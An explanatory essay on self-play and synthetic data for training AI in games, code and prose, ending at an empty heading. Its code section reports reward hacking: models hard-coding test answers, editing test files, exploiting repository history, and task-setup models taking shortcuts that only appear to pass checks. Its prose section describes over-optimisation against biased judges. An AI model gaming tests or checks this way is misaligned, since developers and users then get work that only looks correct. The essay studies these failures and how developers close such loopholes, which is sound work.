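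Harder games take far more compute. Each increase in board size, such as from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Training on a 9 × 9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the same rate held up to 19 × 19, which nobody has tested, training would take that card nearly 100,000 years. A developer with unlimited data could therefore still be very far from perfect play for lack of compute.

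Compute can also go into search while the program plays. Jones found that a player trained with a tenth of the compute could match a better-trained one by searching about 15 times as many positions before each move. He had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less compute than gaining it through training. He explains that a similar multiple is enough because a search has to find a good move in just one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

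### Games that depend on other people

Silver and colleagues say that their method applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. A two-player game of this kind has a best strategy, which guarantees a certain result against any opponent. A program that gets close to that strategy doesn't need to know anything about people, because an opponent who plays strangely can only do worse.

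Other games lack this convenience. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock loses to one that learns to play paper, which loses to one that plays scissors, which loses to one that plays rock. Each version beats the previous one, but the last is no better than the first. AlphaGo's designers chose opponents at random from a pool of earlier versions to reduce the risk of overfitting to a single opponent.

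AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, first trained on replays of human games instead of starting from random play. StarCraft players see only part of the map and have to guess what the opponent is doing elsewhere. Human replays show which plans people use, whereas a program playing only itself may prepare for plans that no human would try.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. Self-play without human data worked in a two-player version, but it worked less well in the full game when the program had to play with human-like partners. With more than two players, success depends partly on whether the others cooperate, and people have conventions for offering an alliance or recognising a betrayal.

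A much simpler game shows why self-play can miss such conventions. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep to the left or to the right. They score one point if they choose the same rule and none if they don't. A program that plays this game against itself may happen to settle on the left and then score a point every time. But it will score nothing when it plays with people who keep to the right.

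In this example, the simulator and verifier are perfect and the opponent is exactly matched. More compute doesn't help, because further self-play only makes the program more certain to choose the left. The program lacks one fact about people, which a look at a real road would supply. So a program can have unlimited data about a game and still be limited by data when it plays with humans.

### The same four conditions for language

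Language relies heavily on such conventions. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and each meaning is correct only because speakers of that language use the word that way.

A language model can easily produce more text, and adding a sentence to a page is as exact as placing a stone on a Go board. But the page doesn't show how the sentence will affect a reader, which is what a writer wants to know. A developer could use a second model to simulate the reader, though its reactions would be guesses learned from human text and so less exact than the rules of Go.

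Finding a verifier is harder still. Software tests can partly verify code, but no rule determines which of two essays is better. A model can improve on its first attempt by writing several drafts, much as a search considers several moves, but somebody must then pick the best one. AlphaGo Zero's search could rely on the network's evaluations because training kept correcting them against real game results, and evaluations of drafts have no such correction.

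A language model can converse with a copy of itself, but most conversations have no winner, and in many of them the copy is more like the partner on the narrow road than an opponent in Go.

*Self-Play By Analogy*, an essay by a self-described relative outsider to the field, argues from these differences that language models will not overcome a data shortage by talking to themselves. It compares a program in self-play to an isolated group of people. If the group plays noughts and crosses for a year, it should reach the same strategies as the rest of the world, because bad strategies lose. The essay attributes this to the game's evident rules, direct competition and clear measure of success.

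If the group spends its time talking, it tends to develop a dialect, because nothing penalises the small changes in its speech and they accumulate. According to the essay, the same should happen to a language model that trains on its own conversations. Its peculiarities would grow as its own text outweighed the human text. A second model could translate the dialect, but that model would have to learn from the same limited supply of human writing.

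The essay also doubts that self-talk would improve a model's knowledge of the world. It draws on research into *group polarisation*, the tendency of people who discuss an issue among themselves to end up with a more extreme version of their original view. This happens partly because of social pressure, which the essay does not expect in a model, and partly because the group hears mostly arguments for its own side, which could affect a model too. The model's beliefs might become more consistent with one another without becoming truer, though the essay is unsure about this.

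The dialect argument is strongest when the model's unfiltered conversations replace human text. The experiments on model collapse showed that keeping the original text in the mixture limits such drift. A model with its own dialect would also fail to communicate with people, but it wouldn't necessarily lack skill. The essay considers the reply that such a model could still become better at reasoning, so it also needs the second argument about knowledge.

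That argument rests on the idea that a model talking to itself can only work out what its existing knowledge implies. The same was true of AlphaGo Zero, which found corner sequences that professionals had never known, although everything it discovered about Go follows from a short list of rules. Working out implications can teach a learner a great deal if something exposes its mistakes. Playing Go does this because a wrong belief about a position eventually loses games, but a wrong belief about minimum wages can persist through any number of conversations, and more fluent arguments will only make it look better supported.

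The essay's remedy is to let models test their ideas against the world as well as against themselves. A reader responded with a link to research in which a model plays an adversarial language game against itself, reportedly improving its reasoning. This game is less of an exception than it seems, because its designers added rules and competition that ordinary conversation lacks.

### Could human games alone have been enough?

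In an online exchange about synthetic data, two commenters argued over whether Go needed self-play. One said he would be "genuinely surprised" if a model trained repeatedly on human games from before 2014 had reached AlphaZero's level. He expected it to imitate the range of human play and perhaps become slightly better than the best human, because nothing in its training rewarded it for going further.

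The other replied that the trouble with Go might be that people had played too few games. He thought that with far more human games at the same level of play, developers could tune a model to superhuman strength with little compute. The first found this surprising, because those games were well below AlphaZero's standard, and a model trained to predict them would play only as well as a strong human. The other answered that a model could combine what all the players know.

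Nobody has run the experiment with the vast supply of human games that the second commenter had in mind, but the existing evidence favours the first commenter. Within a day, self-play overtook the network that learned from 160,000 human games, and the chess network that imitated players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. More games at the same level would help a model predict what people play in each position, but would provide little evidence about a good move that almost nobody plays. A model trained by self-play can try that move and learn from the result.

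The second commenter also pointed out that synthetic data can help even if it is less useful per token than human data, because a developer can make more of it after the human supply has run out. This holds even if he was wrong about Go. He was unsure whether language models would need synthetic data, since people have written far more text than they have recorded games of Go, and that text may already contain most of the general skills a researcher uses.

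## Can code be trained the way games are?

Developers can train a language model to code by trial and error, using software tests to score its programs much as the rules of Go are used to score a finished game. Because the model isn't copying human solutions, it could in principle become better than human programmers.

### Learning from test results

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The model writes eight programs, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A computer runs each program on test lists and scores it 1 if all the answers are right and 0 otherwise. Two of the eight pass.

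The Chinese company DeepSeek used a method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) to learn from such scores in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The average here is 0.25. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the number of attempts when calculating the standard deviation, which gives √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A passing program therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and a failing one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training makes every token in the two passing programs more likely and every token in the six failing ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It also limits how much the model can change in one update.

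The method is crude, like the original AlphaGo's training. When a program fails, training makes every line in it less likely, even if nine of its ten lines are sound. This mostly evens out over many tasks, because sound lines appear more often in programs that pass.

Rare successes count for more. If only one program in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. But if all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

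### Why the model still needs human code

A model can start learning by trial and error only if it sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 64 attempts have a 47 per cent chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.99^64). If each attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance, that chance falls to 0.6 per cent, and a developer would need nearly 7,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

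A Go program that plays itself at random still wins half its games, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first results. A language model with random parameters would choose each token from perhaps 50,000 possibilities, so its chance of writing one particular program of 20 tokens would be about one in 10^94. Random sampling would not find that program with any feasible amount of compute. Pretraining on human code raises the chance of success enough for reinforcement learning to start. Similarly, the DeepSeek team says that the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain its base model included a large amount of mathematics and code, which allowed the model to produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to choose between.

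Partial credit also helps. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) scored each attempt by the fraction of required checks it passed, so the model could still learn from eight incomplete programs because their scores could differ. An attempt scored zero if it broke any feature that had worked before.

### Contest problems

DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Fixed rules checked the answers in mathematics, and a compiler and test cases checked the programs. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, the model made about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different questions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, was rated 1444 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, above 80 per cent of human competitors. Its answers grew longer during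 training as it began to check and revise its reasoning, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this to imitate at that stage.

After further training, including fine-tuning on chosen examples, the finished model, R1, reached a Codeforces rating of 2029, above 96 per cent of competitors. DeepSeek reported less progress on ordinary software engineering. Tests of whole software projects take a long time to run, which slows training, so the team had not yet done much large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks.

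*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports ratings for OpenAI's models on the same site. GPT-4o was OpenAI's ordinary language model at the time, while the o-series models had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. All the test contests took place after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Human competitors below it |
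|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, with hand-designed selection of answers | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8% |

These models passed the middle of the human range and nearly reached the top. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute each one took, so we can't tell whether a tenfold increase in compute improved performance as much near the top as it did lower down.

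The o1-ioi system also entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, used a selection procedure to choose 50 submissions per problem, and scored 213 points out of 600. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, so that the contest's own tests replaced the selection procedure, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The system had therefore already been writing programs good enough for a gold medal, but its selection procedure had failed to identify them. An o3 model with more reinforcement learning scored 396 with only 50 submissions per problem.

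For some problems, o3 learned to build its own verifier. It wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, ran it and its main solution on small random inputs, and compared the outputs. OpenAI's engineers had designed a related procedure by hand for o1-ioi, but they did not program this one into o3.

### Models that set their own tasks

People wrote the contest problems in these experiments, and the supply is limited. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model invents its own problems. In each round it proposes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the output from the program and input, a suitable input from the program and output, or a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Before accepting a task, the computer checks that the program runs without error,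 avoids risky packages and gives the same output twice.

The model also earns a reward for setting good tasks. If it solves its own task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for proposing the task is 1 − s, except that a task it never solves earns 0. A task it solves one time in ten thus earns 0.9. The tasks get harder as the model improves, so they serve the same purpose as an evenly matched opponent in Go.

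The team gave the model one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code raised its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on three coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on six mathematics tests. It did slightly better on coding than similar models trained on thousands of human-written problems. Its coding gains were uneven, at nearly 12 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, but only 0.3 on a test of basic Python functions. Larger models gained more overall, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and about 13 at 14 billion.

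"Zero data" here means no human-written tasks after pretraining. The base model's pretraining data already included a great deal of human code, and a Llama model that started out much weaker gained only 3.2 points.

Another limitation is that a model can learn only about Python from the Python interpreter. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person with only an interpreter could learn every detail of the language but would gain none of the experience that programmers have built into real software. Go doesn't have this limitation, because everything that matters in Go follows from its rules.

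### Self-play on real software

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, therefore used real *repositories*, the collections of files that make up software projects. One model does two jobs. It first explores a repository, works out how to run the tests, breaks the code, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. Then it is given the broken repository and the missing tests, and has to make those tests pass without breaking anything else.

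A computer checks each bug before using it. Tests that passed before must now fail, weakening the tests must hide some of those failures, and repairing any one of the changed files must make at least one failing test pass. The reward for creating a bug that the repairing model fixes in a fraction s of its attempts is

- −1 if the bug fails these checks
- −0.8 if every repair succeeds or every repair fails
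- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The reward is 0.82 for a bug that the model fixes one time in ten and 0.1 for one that it fixes half the time. Failed repairs also become new bugs, which tend to resemble the mistakes a programmer makes halfway through a job.

Self-play training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model also did better than one trained on the same repositories with human-written issue descriptions and tests. This is a strong result for self-play because both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did.

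The researchers still had to steer the process. When they simply told the model to create bugs, it soon settled into trivial one-line changes and learned little from them. It learned more when they told it to delete whole pieces of code or undo past changes. The method also relied on human repositories, although it needed no human descriptions of bugs. A model that restores deleted code is solving problems that people have already solved, so a ten-point gain on ordinary repairs does not yet show that the method can produce the superhuman programmer in the paper's title.

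### Hundreds of thousands of tasks

Other developers produce tasks in bulk from public software projects. On GitHub, a *pull request* is a proposed change to a project, and it often comes with new tests. Developers can turn it into a task by undoing the change and keeping the tests, which serve as the verifier. The original change is a known solution. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes building about 800,000 such tasks in more than nine programming languages, including some with artificially created bugs.

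*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) compares several ways to create bugs. SWE-smith has a language model rewrite part of a program from its description alone, so mistakes arise naturally. BugPilot has a model add a feature and keeps any bugs it introduces by accident. *SWE-at-Scale* itself trains a model on real bug fixes in reverse, so that the model learns to introduce the kinds of bugs people make, including in code it has not seen.

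So the supply version of the forecast is weaker for code than the small stock of human-written code suggested. One repository can yield many tasks, each with many attempts. But the generators mostly produce more tasks of the same kind. *SWE-Hub* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Baidu, argues that existing tasks are mainly short repairs, which do not teach a model to keep the design of a large system consistent. In Tom Davidson's terms, these generators relieve a shortage of quantity but leave a shortage of coverage.

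A small number of well-made tasks can also improve a model a lot. Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, trained a trillion-parameter model on just 1,700 expert-built tasks, with tests hidden from the model. It improved significantly across five separate sets of tasks, and also on the three sets that appeared after the team had collected its training data. Surge AI sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in the result. On one benchmark, most of the original model's failures had been near misses, in which it built most of a feature but left out a requirement, or tested only the cases its program already handled.

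### New ability or greater reliability?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable when it turns near misses into successes, but it is less clear whether it also enables the model to solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring the full range of problems the model can solve.

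Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2 per cent, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If, after reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second, its pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and its pass@256 falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. In one stretch of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved. The researchers also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training with GRPO and tested it on mathematics problems it had not trained on.

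| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from Go to the number of possible strings of text, which is so large that a model can find good answers only by staying close to what it learned in pretraining. The training that follows then concentrates the model further on the answers in that range that already work. The short run of self-play that Miłosz and colleagues gave their chess network had a similar limit. Yue and colleagues did find that a model could gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's answers, but the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to learn from.

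These runs were fairly short. At 128 questions per step and eight attempts per question, 450 steps come to about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model, but in their runs the number of solvable problems fell further as training went on. Training with 32 attempts per question instead of eight helped slightly.

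*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of the tasks may matter more than the length of the training run. Suppose a model solves a hard task once in 10,000 attempts and an easier, related task once in ten. It will learn almost nothing from the hard task directly because it so rarely succeeds. If practice on the easier task raises its success rate on the hard one to 1 per cent, it can then learn the hard task through ordinary training.

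Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, report new ability in a different setting. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding the director of a film and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 at least once and the trained model solved 81. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations of the same training problems lowered the number to 73.

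The evidence for new ability is thin. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems that the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of how much the lists vary without relevant training. Failing a problem 64 times also doesn't prove that it is out of reach, since a model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would do so more often than not. The comparison with fine-tuning is firmer, because there were nine questions that only the model trained by reinforcement learning could solve and one that only the fine-tuned model could.

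The distinction between ability and reliability matters less for long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and each has to be right, a model that gets 90 per cent of steps right finishes the job about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent, it finishes 37 per cent of the time. In practice, the model can now do a job it couldn't do before, even though no single step was new to it. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about single problems, reinforcement learning can still produce large gains in what a model can build. Their result does imply that those gains depend on pretraining, and so indirectly on human code, more than AlphaGo Zero's gains depended on human games.

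### When the tests are wrong

The rules of Go always identify the right winner, but software tests can pass wrong programs and fail correct ones. Suppose the tests for a sorting function use only the lists [3, 1, 2] and [9, 7, 8]. A program that hard-codes those two answers passes, and GRPO gives it the same advantage as a program that sorts any list. Other tests fail correct programs, for instance by requiring a particular error message that the task never mentioned. OpenAI had people screen the original SWE-bench for such flaws before it published SWE-bench Verified.

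More compute can make the problem worse. If a model finds a trick in one attempt out of 1,000 and a real solution in one out of 10,000, it will usually find the trick first. Training then makes the trick more likely, and soon the model rarely tries anything else. Go doesn't have this problem, because a program that finds an unexpected way to win has become better at Go.

Developers have learned to close the obvious loopholes. Wei and colleagues delete the repository's history before the model starts work, because it may contain the solution, and restore the original test files before scoring, in case the model has edited them. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also describes deleting the history, and it reports that simple checks can approve tasks whose intended tests never run. If such a task reports success whatever the model writes, every attempt scores the same and the compute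 is wasted. The Qwen team ran into the problem one stage earlier, when the models setting up the tasks took shortcuts that only appeared to satisfy its checks.

### What tests leave out

A program can pass every test and still be badly made. Two versions of a payroll system might calculate the same wages, though one keeps the tax rate in a single place and the other repeats it in 40 files. Both would get the same test score, but when the rate changes, the second version would need 40 corrections, and somebody would probably miss one.

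In principle, a developer could automatically check part of good design by asking the model to make a series of later changes to its own code and scoring how many succeed. But each attempt would take many times as long, and the developer would have to guess which changes will be needed in the future.

Tests don't help in deciding what to build. They check a program against a specification, but someone first has to decide whether customers want a payroll system or a better calendar. SWE-Hub includes tasks in which a model builds a whole repository from a written description, but the description already contains that decision. The only real test of the choice is whether people use the software, which takes months to find out and which no computer can simulate exactly.

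### Projects that take months

In 2025 a critic of *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, argued that a shortage of data on long tasks could delay superhuman programmers by years or even decades. To work on a six-month project, a model would have to keep track of at least a million tokens of code, experimental results and feedback. On this view, it could learn to do so only from records of whole projects, including the false starts and the reasons for each change, and almost no such records are public. The critic compared this to training a model on three-word phrases and expecting it to write coherent paragraphs. Models could not produce the missing records because they can't yet do good long-term work.

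The comparison with phrases applies to imitation, but a model that learns from scores needs a task and a verifier, not example solutions. R1-Zero learned to write chains of reasoning thousands of tokens long without fine-tuning on examples of them, although its pretraining text had contained some reasoning. A model can also generate useful data for something it does badly, as AlphaGo Zero did when it began by playing at random. The model has to succeed often enough for the verifier to find the successes, and it can work up to long tasks through shorter ones.

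Progress since then also counts against an early stall. When the critic wrote, leading models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about an hour. By the spring of 2026, METR, which measures this, put that task length at 16 hours or more for a leading model. But six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or six more doublings, and nobody has shown that training on shorter tasks will enable models to complete tasks that long.

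The stronger part of the argument concerns time. Each step of reinforcement learning normally starts from the model that the last one produced. A developer can run thousands of attempts at once, but can't finish a step until its attempts are done. R1-Zero took 10,400 steps. If each attempt lasted an hour, training would take 14 months, and if each lasted a day, 28 years. Developers can shorten this by using fewer steps, giving partial credit along the way, or updating the model without waiting for the slowest attempts. Even so, a project that takes months because it has to wait for users or physical experiments can't provide feedback as fast as a Go game. A single pass or fail at the end would also do very little to identify which of a thousand decisions was the bad one.

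### Which code meets the conditions for self-play?

Self-play in Go relied on a fast, exact simulator. For a self-contained program, the computer is that simulator, because running the program shows exactly what it does. Simulation is slower for a large system whose tests take hours, and it is no longer exact when the program depends on customers, other companies' services or machinery.

Contest problems with thorough tests have an exact verifier, and so does any task where a slow, trusted program can check a fast one. o3 checked its own work this way. Making such programs faster is probably the software task most like Go, because speed can be timed and the score can keep improving past that of the best human programmer. Ordinary repairs can be verified only as well as their tests allow, and design can be verified only indirectly.

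The model must also be able to produce better work than it usually does, as AlphaGo Zero did by searching. For code, it can write many programs and keep those that pass the tests, which raised o1-ioi's score from 213 points to 362. This works only if the model already has some realistic chance of success, which still comes largely from training on human code.

A model learning to code has no opponent to challenge it, so it needs a supply of tasks at the edge of its ability. Absolute Zero and the self-play on repositories show that a model can create these tasks itself, at least when they are short puzzles and repairs. To create tasks that involve building whole applications, it would also have to invent the requirements, and a computer cannot check whether those are worth meeting.

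Contest problems, small algorithms and speed improvements therefore meet all four conditions once pretraining has given the model a start. Bug fixes and small features in well-tested repositories come close to meeting them. The premise that compute cannot replace human examples is largely false for these kinds of code, but it remains plausible for designing large systems that must last for years and for deciding what software people need.

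## What can train a model to write better than people do?

To write better than the people it imitates, a model must be able to learn which of two attempts is better, even when no person has written anything like the better one. Developers can use the final score in Go and software tests in code, but for most prose they have to rely on what readers say they prefer.

### Why prose has no exact verifier

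Readers disagree about which of two texts is better. Researchers measure agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) had two groups compare short pieces of literary prose by people and by prompted models. When judging which piece was better written, the 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes had a kappa of 0.41, and the 516 college-educated general readers had 0.08. If readers pick each text about half the time, a kappa of 0.08 means that two readers agree on only 54 of every 100 pairs of texts.

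How much raters agree also depends on what they are asked to judge. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites one set of creativity tests on which agreement between experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. It also cites a scale for psychological depth on which human raters reached 0.72 by a related measure. A judge can therefore learn something from human ratings, but it can't match every reader, because readers sometimes disagree with each other.

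What counts as good writing also depends on its purpose. A pump manual should use the same word for the same valve every time, but that repetition would make a short story tedious. *StoryAlign* (2026) contrasts writing with mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can mark an answer right or wrong.

Even if finished work could be scored with perfect accuracy, a model would have few records of drafts and revisions to learn from. It would also need many attempts to discover which of several thousand words had affected the score.

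### Which kinds of writing have a measurable result?

Researchers can measure how well writing persuades by asking people how far they agree with a policy before and after reading an argument for it, or by counting how much they give to a charity.

The quality of summaries and technical explanations can be partly measured. A second model can check each statement in a summary against the original document, but which points belong in the summary depends on the reader. A developer can test instructions for setting up a router by having people who have never set one up follow them. This test takes time, but it doesn't require anyone to have good taste in writing.

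Literary fiction has the fewest useful measures of quality. Sales and prizes come years after the writing and depend on many things besides the prose, so in practice developers have to ask readers what they like.

### Learning a score from pairs of texts

Most reward models learn from pairs, because it is easier to say which of two stories is better than to give each a consistent mark. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which has the same form as the formula for chess ratings. The reward model gives each text a score r, and the predicted probability that a reader prefers text A to text B is

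P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The predicted probability that a reader prefers A is 73 per cent. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the reader's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the reader picks A and 1.31 if the reader picks B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more. If three readers in four pick A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is 1.10, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 75 per cent.

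Each text gets a single score, which hides differences in taste. If 60 per cent of readers prefer spare prose and 40 per cent prefer ornate prose, the spare version of a story scores about 0.4 higher. A language model trained to get the highest score will then always write spare prose, even for the readers who prefer ornate prose.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested whether existing reward models can recognise good writing or only detect mistakes. Eleven trained annotators rated English and Chinese creative writing from 20 language models. The researchers kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, and removed texts with obvious errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. Four ordinary reward models picked the better text 52.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Leading reward models score about 95 per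 cent on a standard benchmark that mostly tests for factual errors, unsafe content and failure to follow instructions.

The 52.7 per cent is approximate because two of the four models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error. The low figure may also reflect the training data of these models, one of which was built for mathematics.

### Votes from real readers

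Reward models do better when trained on readers' reactions to stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a shared prompt. Stories collect more votes the longer they are online, so *LitBench* kept only pairs in which the more popular story was newer. It also required a clear difference in votes and removed pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one.

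Researchers trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories and tested them on another 2,480. The best Bradley–Terry model, with 8 billion parameters, picked the more popular story 78 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general language model they tried as a judge, picked it 73 per cent of the time without this training.

The researchers then tested the reward model on new stories. For each of 40 prompts, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories, and had the reward model pick the best and the worst. When 46 crowd-workers compared these, they preferred the reward model's top pick 57 per cent of the time and its bottom pick 41 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, but the reward model's margin is still small for the best and worst of such a large batch. A reward model trained on human stories may be much less reliable on stories written by a model.

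Votes also reflect the tastes of the forum's users. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. A model trained on these votes might become the forum's best writer but still be unable to write a good novel.

### Scoring against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, that a language model uses to score each draft. A rubric for an essay might give five points for a clear thesis, three for answering the main objection and two for avoiding clichés. An essay that has a clear thesis and avoids clichés but doesn't answer the main objection would score 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Developers can see what a rubric rewards and can write a new one for each task.

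*RAVEL* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 annotators with backgrounds in writing scored texts by language models, and a model judge had to pick the text that the annotators had rated higher. On complete writing tasks, the judge was right 92 per cent of the time with its rubric and 72 per cent without it. A high-quality reference text helped more, adding 36 percentage points. Much of the judge's accuracy therefore depended on having a good example of the same piece of writing to compare with, and no such example exists for work better than anything people have written.

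The best model judges can be about as reliable as a single human reader. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three people and several models rated 200 retold stories for qualities such as logic and completeness. Ratings by Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median human rating, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each person's ratings had a correlation of 0.40, on average, with the median of the other two. Neither correlation is high, and the comparison slightly favours Gemini because the median of three people is steadier than the median of two.

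### Comparing drafts side by side

A judge can also read two drafts together, write out its reasons and then choose. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that this avoids some faults of scoring each draft separately, such as a bias towards long answers. Its judge agreed with human preferences in 80.7 per cent of cases. For older judges, it reports 73.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78 per cent for the best conventional reward models. These figures match the *LitBench* results, so the test probably used the same 2,480 pairs. If so, the gain over a simple Bradley–Terry model is less than three points.

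It is unclear how much it helps a reward model to write out its reasons before choosing the better text. *Beyond Correctness* reports 81.8 per cent accuracy for models that do this, but that was the best model's result in English. The three such models averaged about 65 per cent over both languages, still well above the 52.7 per cent for ordinary reward models. Fein and colleagues found the opposite effect. Their judge was right 78 per cent of the time when it only named the better story, and 72 per cent when it reasoned first.

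*Writing-Zero* (2025) used reinforcement learning, mainly for writing in Chinese, with rewards from a judge that compares drafts. This is harder for a judge than sorting existing texts, because training gradually leads the model to produce whatever texts the judge scores highest, including kinds the judge wasn't trained on.

### When the score rises and the writing gets worse

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

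score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose a judge is biased towards length and adds half a point for every 100 words. A model's essays are too thin at 400 words, with a true quality of 5. They are best at 800 words, with a quality of 6, and at 1,200 words padding lowers it to 5. The judge scores them 7, 10 and 11. As training makes the essays longer, the score and the quality both rise at first, but between 800 and 1,200 words the score keeps rising while the quality falls. This is called *over-optimisation*, and a developer who watches only the score cannot see it.

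In 2022, Gao and colleagues used one reward model, the "gold" model, to stand in for true human judgement, and trained a language model to score well on a second reward model that approximated the gold one. As *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises the result, training beyond a certain point lowered the scores that the gold model gave.

The problem persists with newer judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a rubric for each question. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. During training, three leading models from different companies also applied the same rubrics, but their scores were not used to train the model.

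With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, among the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. Often the weak judge had accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, or one that was on topic but never made the required point. On a separate medical benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

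A better judge did not solve the whole problem. Even after the model trained with the strong judge, strong judges comparing answers without a rubric ranked its answers from before training above those from after. The new answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judge had applied the rubrics correctly, but they mostly rewarded answers for what they included and left out other qualities. This experiment covered medicine and science, where people can at least check the facts. An essay rubric could fail in the same way, for instance by rewarding vivid images so much that the model puts one in every sentence.

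Developers can limit the damage from training against an imperfect judge by stopping early, averaging several reward models, or dropping some criteria at random so that the rubric varies between steps. *RubricArmor* presents a way to find and repair faults in a rubric before training starts. All of these except stopping early let developers train for longer, but none gives the judge a definition of good writing.

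### Fifty metaphors about time

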